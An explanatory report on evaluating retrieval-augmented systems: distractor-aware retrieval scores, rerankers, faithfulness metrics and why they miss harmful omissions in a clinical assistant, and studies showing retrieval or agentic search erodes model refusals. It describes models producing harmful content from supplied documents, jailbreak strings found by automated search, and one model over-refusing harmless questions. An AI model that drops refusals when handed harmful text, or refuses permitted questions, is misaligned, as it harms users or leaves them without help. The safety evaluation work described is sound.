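A single bad passage can make a model's answers much worse. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) altered one passage in prompts for MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, so that it conflicted with the correct answer. Accuracy fell from 35.1% to 22.8%. In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), adding one distractor lowered answer quality by more than 26% on questions that combine two facts and by about 14% on those that combine three or four.

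### A score that subtracts for distractors

Trappolini and colleagues propose a retrieval score called Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain (UDCG). It starts by giving each passage a utility,

$$u(q,p) = R(q,p)\,\big(1 - P(\text{no response} \mid q, p)\big),$$

where $R$ is 1 if the passage contains the information needed to answer the question and −1 if it doesn't. A relevant passage has a high utility if the model can find the answer in it, and a distractor has a negative utility equal in size to its strength. For a list of $k$ passages,

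$$\text{UDCG} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{S}{k} - \gamma\cdot\frac{D}{k}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $S$ is the total utility of the relevant passages, and $D$ is the total strength of the distractors. The constant $\gamma$ sets how much distractors count. The study sets $\gamma$ to 1/3, so three distractors cancel out one relevant passage of the same strength.

Suppose a prompt has five passages, and the one relevant passage has a utility of 0.9. With four distractors of strength 0.1,

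$$\text{UDCG} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{0.9}{5} - \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{4 \times 0.1}{5}\right) = \sigma(0.153) \approx 0.54.$$

With four distractors of strength 0.9,

$$\text{UDCG} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{0.9}{5} - \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{4 \times 0.9}{5}\right) = \sigma(-0.060) \approx 0.49.$$

With $\gamma = 1/3$, the score can only range from about 0.42, for a list of full-strength distractors, to 0.73, for a list of fully useful passages. The stronger distractors lower the score by about a sixth of that range.

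To test UDCG, the study drew ten sets of five passages for each question and ranked them by the model's response, with correct answers first, declining to answer second and wrong answers last. Averaged over six models and five datasets, UDCG had a Spearman correlation of 0.64 with this ranking, compared with 0.58 for precision and 0.54 for nDCG. eRAG, which labels each passage by the answer it produces alone, did worst. Only part of the improvement comes from subtracting for distractors. On the Natural Questions dataset, leaving out that term lowered the correlation by about 0.025, and treating all relevant passages as equally useful lowered it by another 0.03. Half of the sets contained no relevant passage by design, so the correlations might be lower for real rerankers, which produce lists that are more alike.

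A second experiment matters more for safety. The researchers took 25 retrieved passages per question and picked the best five, once by plain relevance labels and once by utility. Both methods put every relevant passage ahead of every irrelevant one, so they differed mainly in which irrelevant passages filled the remaining places. The table gives the percentages of questions that each model answered correctly and incorrectly. The models declined to answer the rest.

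| Model | Correct, by relevance | Correct, by utility | Wrong, by relevance | Wrong, by utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 71.6 | 72.9 | 15.0 | 8.2 |
| Llama 8B | 73.5 | 75.1 | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama 70B | 78.4 | 80.2 | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4B | 74.2 | 76.0 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 76.2 | 76.9 | 13.3 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 72.1 | 73.5 | 9.4 | 4.8 |

Removing strong distractors raised correct answers by less than two points but cut wrong answers by 40% to 68%. A team that tracked only accuracy would see almost no benefit. The drop in wrong answers matters in the clinic because an assistant that answers wrongly may order the wrong dose, while one that declines can send the doctor a question. A live system could not copy this passage selection exactly, because most of the passages were labelled by a judge model that could see the correct answer.

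UDCG still doesn't account for how much a wrong answer could harm the patient. Suppose one passage could lead the model to give the wrong storage temperature for syringes, and another could lead it to double a dose. If the model answers from each with probability 0.9, both passages have a utility of −0.9 and lower the score equally, because the size of the utility depends only on how likely the model is to answer.

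Like eRAG, UDCG has trouble with answers that need several passages. A model that sees only the standard dose table will probably give the kidney patient the standard dose, so UDCG would score the table as a strong distractor rather than as useless. Trappolini and colleagues note that they did not test such questions. UDCG also requires the model's output probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

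### Position in the prompt

Some models use a passage less reliably when it sits in the middle of a long prompt, which researchers call the lost-in-the-middle effect. Trappolini and colleagues moved one relevant passage through a list of irrelevant ones and found that Qwen 7B was most accurate when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end. This conflicts with nDCG, which gives a relevant passage less credit the further down the list it appears.

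The position of the answer has a small effect in recent models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the document with the answer at five positions among 20 documents, using 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. Part of each gap may be due to chance, since the highest of five results will nearly always exceed the lowest. Some gaps were larger in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. Position had almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering.

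Position probably matters even less in ordinary use than in these experiments. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the bias becomes marginal in practical RAG systems when it affects distractors as well as relevant passages. The UDCG results are consistent with this, since a version of the score with a separate learned weight for each position had the same average correlation with outcomes (0.64) as the version that ignores position.

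A ranking score that rewards early positions can favour the retriever that leads to worse answers. *EncouRAGe* (Strich, Scharfenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared RAG methods using mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document. On HotpotQA, embedding search scored 68.8 out of 100 and BM25 only 29.1. But BM25 led to better answers, with an F1 score (word overlap with the answer key) of 40.5 against 37.1. This is probably because all ten retrieved documents went into the prompt, and BM25's ten included the right one 98.4% of the time, compared with 82.5% for embedding search.

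Rank matters much more when the prompt can't hold the whole list, because it usually decides which passages the system drops.

### Answers lost in packing

*Recall Is Not Enough* tests a measure called answer-in-context, which is 1 if the correct answer appears in the text the model receives and 0 if it doesn't. The main experiments used several methods to pack passages for HotpotQA questions into 160 tokens, or roughly 120 words. In 7,739 runs, the search had perfect recall, meaning it found every supporting passage. Packing still lost the answer in 27% of these runs, although a minority of those prompts expressed it in other words. F1 averaged 0.61 when the packed text contained the answer and 0.20 when it didn't.

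Across 2,500 runs, including those with imperfect retrieval, answer-in-context correlated with F1 at 0.50, compared with 0.31 for recall. The two measures also carry different information. In a larger set of runs, recall alone explained 8.5% of the variation in F1, and adding answer-in-context raised this to 25.7%.

Changes to the packing method suggest that the link between having the answer in the prompt and F1 is causal. A tool that shortens text by deleting words lost the answer from about 24 more prompts per 100 than the paper's own packing method, and F1 was 0.125 lower. On another dataset, a method that fit more of the supporting documents into the prompt, but no more of the answers, left F1 unchanged.

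The 27% figure comes from an unusually small prompt, and most systems would lose fewer answers. But a larger prompt has its own drawback. Muthyam (2026) found this in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* by varying the number of retrieved passages. The space for the passages was about 450 tokens.

| Passages retrieved | Found the source paragraph | Answer in the prompt | F1 |
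|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 0.510 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 0.540 |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 0.474 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 0.426 |

Going from three passages to five put the correct answer in more prompts but made the model's answers worse. The extra passages may have distracted the model. The model was also old and small, and it could read only 512 tokens. Prompts with five passages averaged 470 tokens, so some probably ran over the limit. In a current system, answers would start getting worse at a different number of passages, but the experiment shows why a team should check the model's answers as well as the contents of the prompt.

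Answers can also disappear before any search. Muthyam split documents into pieces and discarded very short ones, as many systems do. This removed the answers to 23 of 500 questions with 80-token pieces, but only 3 with 140-token pieces. An evaluator who computes recall only over the remaining pieces will miss these losses.

Answer-in-context doesn't measure whether safety warnings reach the model. Suppose the clinic's guidance gives a dose in one sentence and warns in the next never to combine the drug with a certain painkiller. If packing keeps the dose and cuts the warning, a question about the dose still gets an answer-in-context score of 1. To catch this, an evaluator would need to list the warnings that must stay in the context along with the answer.

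### Whether rerankers help

A reranker should reduce all of these problems by moving useful passages up and distractors down, but results vary widely. In *SciRet*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) applied a general reranker, trained on web searches, to abstracts of scientific papers about COVID-19, and precision@5 fell from 0.600 to 0.404.

That drop shows only that the reranker disagreed with the original ranking, not which of the two was better. The researchers had no human relevance labels, so they counted the top three passages from the original ranking as the relevant ones. The original ranking therefore got the highest possible score, three relevant passages in its top five, and any reranker could only match it or do worse. The test also used only 15 questions.

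Strich and colleagues tested two rerankers on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets and scored both the rankings and the answers. Ranking scores rose in almost every case, but the gains were meaningful only on HotpotQA and on FinQA, a set of questions about company reports. Answer scores mostly stopped improving once the system chose its ten passages from about 30 candidates, even where ranking scores continued to rise. On questions about tables, neither reranker made a notable difference. Reranking also made the system two to four times slower.

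Reranking can also work poorly when the reranker receives too few candidates. In *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (2026), a study of financial documents, recall@5 after reranking was 0.458 with 20 candidates, 0.826 with 50 and 0.888 with 100. Better retrieval did improve answers in this study, where the share of correct numbers rose from 0.251 with BM25 to 0.282 with a combined search and 0.350 with oracle context.

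*Less is More for RAG* (2026) found that the correlation between nDCG@5 and F1 could turn negative when five passages went into the prompt. Passages that are all relevant can still repeat one another or differ in small details, which makes the answer less stable. Filtering out passages that gave the model little help lowered nDCG but raised F1.

The same reranker can also help or hurt depending on the rest of the system. Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study of Metacognitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, added six rerankers to MetaRAG, a system that critiques its draft answers and searches again if necessary. Across two language models and two datasets, reranking raised the share of exactly correct answers in 18 of 24 combinations. The best reranker raised it from 41.5% to 46.7% on HotpotQA with Llama 3.3.

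They then added the two best rerankers to SIM-RAG, which uses a small trained model to decide when to stop searching. With Llama 3.3, a reranker called BGE cut exact matches on HotpotQA from 43.1% to 21.4%, although it had improved MetaRAG from 41.5% to 43.6%. The researchers suggest that SIM-RAG's stopping model had been trained on results without reranking and did not work well with the new order, but they did not test that explanation directly. Testing BGE on its own would not have revealed the problem.

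### Training a reranker on answer quality

Most rerankers learn from relevance labels, so they learn to find passages on the right topic. In *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead train a reranker on the answers that its rankings produce, a method they call ReRanking Preference Optimization (RRPO).

For each training question, BM25 supplies 100 candidate passages. The reranker scores each one and samples passages one at a time, favoring those with higher scores. After every pick, a fixed language model answers the question from the passages picked so far, and the answer receives a reward. Training compares these rewards with those for the original reranker's top choices at the same steps and makes the picks that did better more likely, while limiting how far the reranker can move from its original version. Because the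 language model answers from all the picked passages together, the reranker can learn to choose passages that work well in combination, which it couldn't learn from labels that rate each passage's relevance separately.

RRPO's gains are consistent but modest. On HotpotQA, F1 was 35.4 with BM25 alone, 41.2 with the best ordinary reranker and 43.2 after RRPO. The trained reranker also improved answers from models not used in its training, including GPT-4o. But RRPO did not make up for a poor initial reranker. One untrained reranker lowered F1 on HotpotQA from 35.4 to 25.7, and training raised it only to 27.7.

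The reward for each answer is

$$r = \text{EM} + \text{F1} + \text{Hit}.$$

EM is 1 if the answer matches the key exactly and 0 otherwise. Hit is 1 if the correct answer appears anywhere in the response and −1 otherwise. This scoring works for trivia, where a wrong answer does little harm, but it would be a poor reward for the clinic. Suppose the standard dose is 80 mg once daily, but the right dose for the patient with poor kidney function is 40 mg once daily.

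| Assistant's answer | EM | F1 | Hit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mg once daily | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 80 mg once daily | 0 | 0.75 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Not stated | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The answer with the double dose scores higher than declining to answer because three of its four words match the answer key. Training on this reward would teach the reranker to prefer passages that lead to an overdose over passages that lead the assistant to ask the doctor.

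Giving a reward of 0 for declining and a negative reward for every wrong answer would correctly rank declining above answering wrongly. But an answer that doubled a dose would still be penalized no more than one that gave the wrong storage temperature, unless the penalty also depended on the harm each error could cause.

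## Testing whether grounding scores predict correct and safe answers

Even when the right passages are in the prompt, the language model can ignore them or add claims of its own. Teams check for this with a faithfulness score, the share of claims in an answer that the retrieved passages support. A high score means the answer matches its sources, but the doctor needs an answer that is correct and safe for the patient.

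### Computing faithfulness

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version of the grounding score that evaluators still use. A judge model splits each sentence of the answer into short statements and gives a yes or no verdict on each.

Suppose the clinic's assistant writes, "Give 80 mg once daily with food, starting within an hour of diagnosis." The judge could split this into four statements about the dose, the frequency, the food and the timing. If the passages support everything except the advice about food, the score is 3/4, or 0.75. If the judge keeps the dose and frequency together, the same answer scores 2/3, or 0.67. With four statements, the score is also 0.75 if the model invented the dose instead of the advice about food.

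Es and colleagues compared their score with human judgement on 50 questions about recent events. A model answered each question twice, once using a Wikipedia page and once without it. The higher-scoring answer was the one human annotators chose 95% of the time. This was an easy test because the events were too recent for the model to know about, and it provides little evidence of how well the score distinguishes answers that differ by a single claim.

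Some teams use smaller models or measures of text similarity to check whether sources support an answer, because these cost less to run. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight of these checkers with human labels. It measured how often a checker scores a randomly chosen supported sentence above an unsupported one, where guessing gives 0.5. One entailment model reached 0.90 on a dataset of short claims but 0.53 on a dataset of long answers. A text-similarity measure scored highest on the long answers, at 0.91, but only 0.69 on the short claims. A team therefore needs to test its checker on a sample of its own system's answers.

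Tools also differ in how they score claims that the passages neither support nor contradict. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* used the DeepEval toolkit, and answers written without retrieved passages had an average faithfulness of 0.978, higher than for any of the five retrieval methods (0.893 to 0.902), because there was no text for the answers to contradict. Ragas counts claims as unsupported if the passages neither support nor contradict them. Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, used Ragas to test a system that answers questions about UK clinical guidelines, and models without retrieval scored between 0.348 and 0.596.

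### High scores for harmful answers

Even a perfect checker would only compare the answer with the passages. The table shows four hypothetical answers from the clinic's assistant. The passages support every claim in all four, so each has a faithfulness of 1.0.

| Problem | What the source says | Answer | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated source | An old edition gives the standard dose as 100 mg once daily | "Give 100 mg once daily." | The clinic has since lowered the dose to 80 mg |
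| Wrong patient group | The standard dose is 80 mg once daily | "Give 80 mg once daily." | This patient has poor kidney function and needs 40 mg |
| Missing warning | Patients with poor kidney function need 40 mg once daily and must avoid a certain painkiller | "Give 40 mg once daily." | The patient takes that painkiller |
| Harmful source | A document the user uploaded explains how to poison someone with the drug | An accurate summary of the document | The user may follow it |

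Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot verify the guidelines it retrieves, so it would faithfully repeat any error in them. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate medical AI, adds that guidelines go out of date because revising them means convening many experts.

*Position* also describes a case where following guidelines led to the wrong plan for a patient. OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, retrospectively planned treatment for a real heart patient whose physician had succeeded by cutting back on medicines. Its plan followed the guidelines and raised the dose of a diuretic when the patient needed less of it. Nobody reported a faithfulness score for that answer, but a plan can fully agree with a guideline and still be wrong for the patient.

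The best evidence on missing warnings comes from the clinical test by Lewis and colleagues. Seven clinicians reviewed answers to 70 questions from two versions of the system, one using o4-mini and the other GPT-4.1. Faithfulness was almost perfect for both, at 0.995 and 0.993, but the clinicians marked an average of 3.0 answers as unsafe with o4-mini and 1.0 with GPT-4.1. Most of these answers were unsafe because they left out key details, such as some of the criteria for cancer screening, rather than because the model made something up. A difference of two answers is too small to settle which model is safer, but unsafe answers can clearly occur when faithfulness is above 0.99.

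Omissions also cause much of the potential harm in larger medical tests. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) presents a benchmark of cases that primary-care doctors referred to specialists. According to a summary of its results in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), recommendations from 20 language models and four retrieval-based clinical tools could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models separately for harm from omissions and harm from what they said. The average omission score was higher for every model. For GPT-5.2, it was 1.13, compared with 0.09 for harm from what the model said. These benchmarks did not measure faithfulness, but they suggest that a score that doesn't count omissions will leave out much of the potential harm in medical answers.

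Ragas has a separate score, answer relevance, that is meant to penalise incomplete answers. A model reads the answer and writes several questions that the answer could address, and the score is the average cosine similarity between those questions and the real one. This score would probably not detect the missing painkiller warning, because "Give 40 mg once daily" still looks like a response to a question about the dose.

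### Measuring what an answer leaves out

In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana (2026) measured omissions directly by choosing a subject where a program can list the facts an answer should contain. Models had to explain decisions in Formula One races, such as when to stop for new tyres, using timing data in the prompt. Fixed rules derived the list of facts from the same data. For a driver's tyre strategy, the list contains the number of stops, the laps on which they happened, the changes of tyre type and the finishing position.

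In this study, precision means an answer's faithfulness to the data. Coverage is the share of the listed facts that the answer states correctly. Santillana combines the two with a harmonic mean,

$$\text{combined score} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{coverage}}{\text{precision} + \text{coverage}},$$

which is low if either one is low. An answer that states one true fact and omits nine has a precision of 1, a coverage of 0.1 and a combined score of 0.18.

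The table gives the results for answers in Portuguese.

| Model | Precision | Coverage | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |

Grok, the most precise model, has the lowest combined score, and the least precise model has the highest. Grok's lead in precision is only 0.001, too small to make its first place meaningful. The comparison with Claude is more informative, because Claude's precision is 0.07 lower than Grok's but it covered almost twice as many of the facts.

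Grok did much better in English than in Portuguese. In English it covered 0.838 of the facts and had the best combined score, although a content filter had removed about a third of its questions. Its precision was nearly the same in both languages (0.878 in English and 0.887 in Portuguese), so a team that monitored only faithfulness would have missed that Portuguese speakers were getting about half as much of the relevant information. Taking coverage into account changed which model ranked first in all three languages tested (English, Portuguese and Spanish). In a second test, on weather forecasts, the most precise model again never had the highest coverage.

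Models may omit facts because nobody asked for them, so Santillana also tried a prompt that requested every fact the data could support. Average coverage in English fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and Grok's fell from 0.84 to 0.27. These drops are odd, since the prompt asked for more facts. Santillana warns that an answer can receive a coverage of zero when the model that extracts claims fails to respond, an error that briefly reversed a ranking in the study's own runs. A similar error might explain part of the drop.

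The checker can miss invented claims even when the list is complete. One explanation in the study named a driver and described a swing in the championship, neither of which was in the data. It still got a perfect precision score because the checker extracts only certain types of claim.

Most subjects have no complete list of relevant facts, so evaluators usually measure coverage against the facts that an annotator or a retriever happened to find. If those facts don't include a vital warning about managing a patient with a clot, an answer can omit the warning and still appear complete. Listing the relevant facts is easier for narrow tasks. For example, a pharmacist could write down everything that an answer about one drug's dose must include, such as the amount, the frequency, the adjustment for poor kidney function and the drugs to avoid.

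### Low scores for good answers

Faithfulness can also be low when an answer is exactly what the user needs. Mohammadi's small pilot study, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), gave two models three-part questions on subjects such as visa rules and university admissions. The reference material often covered only some parts, so a model responded well if it answered those and said that it couldn't answer the rest.

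Mohammadi labelled 20 responses by hand and then scored them with Ragas. All 20 scored below 1, including five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims, and no cut-off score separated those five from the others. Ragas had counted as unsupported everything the material did not state, including advice, arithmetic on figures in the material and admissions that the information was missing.

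The sample is far too small to show how often this happens. Even if the five clean responses were independent, five low scores out of five would fit a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 100%. Mohammadi also wrote the labelling rules and was the only labeller. The study concludes that scores like those from Ragas, which measure whether a response stays within its context, are unsuitable when the material is incomplete and the right response is to withhold an answer. It does not call the result a flaw in Ragas.

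The problem would matter in the clinic. Suppose the search finds the standard dose but not the reduction for poor kidney function, and the assistant could give either of these answers:

- "The standard dose is 80 mg once daily. The guidance I found does not cover poor kidney function. Please check with the pharmacist."
- "Give 80 mg once daily."

If the judge treats each sentence as one statement, the careful answer scores 1/3 and the dangerous one scores 1.0. A team that used this score to choose a model or prompt would therefore pick the one that produced the overdose answer.

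Mohammadi's pilot also found that checkers easily miss unsupported claims that overstate the source material. When prompted to answer only from the material, the models almost stopped filling gaps from memory but still made the material sound more definite than it was. For example, one answer presented a score that "most programmes" require as the score that applicants need. One judge model found added claims of this kind in 2% of the covered parts for one model and 8% for the other. A stronger judge found them in 17% and 19% of the same parts. A similar change in the clinic could turn "usually safe with aspirin" into "safe with aspirin".

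### When the supplied text is harmful

The poisoning example in the earlier table involves text that is dangerous even if it is accurate. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, tested how models handle such text. They paired 1,357 harmful texts, on subjects such as violence and self-harm, with nine ordinary tasks and gave the combinations to nine models. A moderation model labelled each response harmful or harmless. A judge model then rated how closely the harmful responses followed the supplied text, on a groundedness scale from 1 to 5.

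| Task | Share of responses that were harmful | Groundedness of harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 51.2% | 4.94 |
| Summarization | 40.0% | 4.96 |
| Polishing the text | 31.9% | 4.94 |
| Writing in the text's style | 9.5% | 3.02 |
| Writing on the text's topic | 7.1% | 3.19 |

When a model translated, summarized or polished a harmful text, nearly all the harmful content in its response came from that text. When it borrowed only the style or topic, it wrote more of the content itself and produced harmful responses much less often. Across all nine tasks, the average groundedness of harmful responses correlated with the share of responses that were harmful (Spearman correlation of 0.82).

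That correlation does not show that grounded answers are more dangerous in general. Chu and colleagues rated groundedness only for harmful responses, and a good translation of a harmless recipe would also score close to 5. The tasks also differ in other ways. The labels record only whether a response contains prohibited content, which doesn't establish that anyone was hurt. For example, a content moderator might have a good reason to translate a hateful post.

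A second experiment better isolates the effect of the source. Six models wrote posts based on hateful texts, using either only the supplied text or their own knowledge as well. Restricting the models to the text raised the share of harmful responses by 32 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo, 23 for Vicuna, 13 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 9 for Gemma, while two Llama models produced none either way. These are old models, but the result matters for retrieval-augmented systems because their prompts often contain the same restriction. It reduces invention when the retrieved passages are sound, but could increase harm when they aren't.

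### What grounding scores are good for

Faithfulness is still worth measuring, mainly because it detects invented claims. In the test by Lewis and colleagues, adding retrieval raised o4-mini's faithfulness score from 0.348 to 0.995, and the clinicians rated none of the resulting answers as completely wrong. In *MAM-AI*, the more faithful of two small models also gave fewer dangerous answers.

Faithfulness also identifies correct answers that aren't based on a source. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), a study of retrieval and question answering in Greek, points out that a correctness score can't detect the missing source. In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) found that a model with no documents correctly answered 38.7% of 199 questions about scientific papers. Readers would have to look up the papers to tell those answers from the wrong ones.

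A grounded answer is easier to check than an invented one, even when both are wrong, because its claims can be traced to passages. If the clinic's assistant gives 100 mg and cites the old edition, the doctor can see the date and reject the dose. The clinic can then remove that edition to prevent the same error for the next patient.

Some evidence also suggests that grounded answers are usually correct. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about long conversations. Across the systems, between 89% and 94% of fully grounded answers were correct (the share of answers that were both correct and fully grounded, divided by the share that were fully grounded). The system that grounded the most answers (82.3%) got about 11% of those answers wrong, compared with 6% for a system that grounded 77.7%.

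Training a model to be better grounded can make it less correct. In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for correct answers, accurate citations and justified refusals. This usually improved the average of the three measures, but one small model's correctness fell from 62.5 to 51.3 on one set of questions. Reporting each measure separately makes such losses easier to see.

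### Comparing the scores with harm

To test whether faithfulness predicts safety in its own system, a team can score each answer in four ways:

- **Faithfulness.** The checker should count contradicted claims separately from claims that the passages don't mention, and leave out admissions of ignorance and advice to consult someone.
- **Coverage.** For each question, an expert lists the facts and warnings that a safe answer needs before seeing any answers.
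- **Source quality.** Someone checks whether each passage behind the answer is current, comes from a reliable body and applies to this patient. According to *ClinicBot* (2026), medical retrieval systems typically treat all the evidence they find as equal.
- **Harm.** A clinician reads the answer and the patient's record, without seeing the other scores, and judges whether following the answer could hurt the patient. A judge model costs less but makes errors of its own. The label should also count harm from failing to act, which *First, do NOHARM* measures with a "do nothing" option. Otherwise, an assistant that never answers will look perfectly safe.

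The team then counts how often the scores agree. Suppose the clinic labels 200 answers and gets these results:

| | Harmful | Not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness of 1.0 | 8 | 162 | 170 |
| Faithfulness below 1.0 | 4 | 26 | 30 |

Faithfulness predicts harm here, since 13.3% of answers scoring below 1.0 are harmful, compared with 4.7% of those with perfect scores. But 8 of the 12 harmful answers have perfect scores, so a filter that blocked every answer below 1.0 would miss them. It would also block 26 harmless answers.

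The eight faithful but harmful answers need the closest reading, and the other scores help sort them. Perhaps four have low coverage because they omit a warning, which the clinic could address by changing the prompt or how it packs passages. Two might rely on an old edition that the clinic should delete. One might apply the standard dose to a kidney patient because the search query left out the patient's condition. The last might accurately summarize a poisoning guide, which the assistant should have refused to do.

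The 26 harmless answers with low scores are also worth reading. Some may give sensible advice that the checker counts as unsupported, in which case the scoring needs to change. Others may contain invented details that happened to do no harm, such as an instruction to take a tablet with food, but an agent that invents those details could also invent a dose.

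## Testing whether safe parts make a safe system

Parts that are harmless on their own can cause harm in combination. Suppose the clinic assistant's language model, used alone, refuses to help the poisoner from the earlier example, and the clinic's collection includes a page that warns pharmacists about overdoses of the blood thinner. Both pass separate safety tests, but only a test of the two together can show whether the model still refuses with that page in its prompt.

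*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that testing agents separately can't establish that a group of them is safe. Suppose there were a test that both agents in a pair passed exactly when the pair was safe. Take four agents, where A1 is dangerous only with B1, and A2 only with B2. A1 and B2 are safe together, so both must pass, and so must A2 and B1 for the same reason. But then A1 and B1 both pass, even though they are dangerous together. Any such test must therefore sometimes be wrong, and experiments are needed to find out how often.

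### Designing the comparison

An evaluator sends the same harmful requests to the same model in several set-ups and compares the share of harmful answers in each. Each set-up should differ from the one before it in only one way. No study covers the whole sequence below, but each step appears in at least one.

| Set-up | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|
| Model alone | |
| Random documents in the prompt | The prompt is longer |
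| Documents on the topic, without the answer | The text is relevant |
| Documents that contain the harmful answer | The answer is available |
| The same documents, fetched with a tool | The model acts before it answers |
| Agent that searches freely | The model chooses queries and sources |

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared a model alone, the same model with documents retrieved using the user's exact words, and an agent that wrote its own queries. The agent gave harmful answers up to twice as often as the model alone. Further training that rewarded only correct answers to ordinary questions raised the agent's rate to as much as three times that of the model alone. A team that tracked only accuracy would have seen this training as an improvement.

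The evaluator also has to judge the runs in which the agent never searches, because a model can give a harmful answer from memory:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{search})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{search}) + P(\text{no search})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no search}).$$

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) measured both terms for seven small open-weight models, mostly from 2024. Each model received 296 harmful requests with a web address it could fetch. Mistral-7B fetched the page only 23 times, and all 23 of those answers were harmful. Counting only harm that followed a fetch gives a rate of 7.8%, the lowest of the seven. But Mistral-7B also answered harmfully in 176 of the 273 runs without a fetch, so its overall rate was 67.2%, the third highest.

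### Safe models with safe documents

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) posed 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models released in 2023 and 2024. Each model answered first from memory, then with five Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved by BM25 and instructions to use only those paragraphs. A moderation model labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

Eight of the eleven models behaved very differently with retrieval, mostly for the worse. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. With retrieval, it gave unsafe answers in all 16 risk categories, up from 7 without it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share changed little, staying at about 1% or below.

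The documents themselves seem the obvious cause, so two judge models checked them. A set of five paragraphs counted as unsafe if both judges flagged at least one of the five. By this standard, 94.7% of the sets were safe, and 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came with safe sets. That might suggest that unsafe documents hardly matter. Converting the study's percentages into approximate counts shows otherwise:

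| Document set | Questions | Unsafe answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,296 | 418 | 7.9% |
| Unsafe | 296 | 93 | 31.5% |

Unsafe answers were four times as likely with an unsafe set of documents as with a safe one. Most unsafe answers came with safe sets only because there were about 18 times as many safe sets. The documents may not explain the whole difference, because most of the unsafe sets were about malware, one of the subjects on which Llama-3-8B was least safe even without retrieval.

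The 31.5% is useful for deciding whether to remove an unsafe document, but the 7.9% matters more to a team hoping that a clean collection will make its system safe. Even if all the document sets had been as harmless as the safe ones, Llama-3-8B would have given unsafe answers to about 7.9% of the questions, far above the 0.3% without retrieval.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when the documents were safe. Sometimes the model used a document for the opposite of its purpose, such as drawing on an explanation of how to counter climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. In other cases, it added harmful details from memory, despite the instruction to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that summarizing sources is too different from the situations in which safety training taught the model to refuse. A single document changed some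 models' behavior, and more documents tended to make it worse.

The eleven models still rank in a similar order by their unsafe answers with and without retrieval, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.8. A team could therefore test the models alone to help choose between them, but not to estimate how often the finished system will be unsafe.

Even the models' safety ranking needs careful interpretation. Gemma-7B rose from sixth safest without retrieval to second safest with it, apparently because it was bad at using documents. It refused 22.2% of 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the supplied paragraphs, while no other model refused more than 4.7%.

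Tests of the model alone can also overstate a danger. The researchers used an automated search to find strings of text that stopped Llama-3-8B from refusing requests when it had no documents. Most of these attacks failed with retrieval on.

### Separating the topic from the answer

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose which documents the models received instead of using a retriever. They wrote harmful questions that a Wikipedia article could answer and tested five open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 on 346 of them. The models answered with no documents, with documents that included the answer (the oracle condition), with documents on the same topic that lacked it, and with random harmless documents. An answer counted as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers flagged it, though the classifiers often disagreed.

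Every model was most harmful when its documents contained the answer. When the documents were on topic but didn't contain the answer, harm was roughly at or below the no-document level for three models, slightly above it for Phi-4, and clearly above it for Qwen-2.5-7B. Random documents led to the least harm, which suggests that a longer prompt isn't enough to make a model unsafe.

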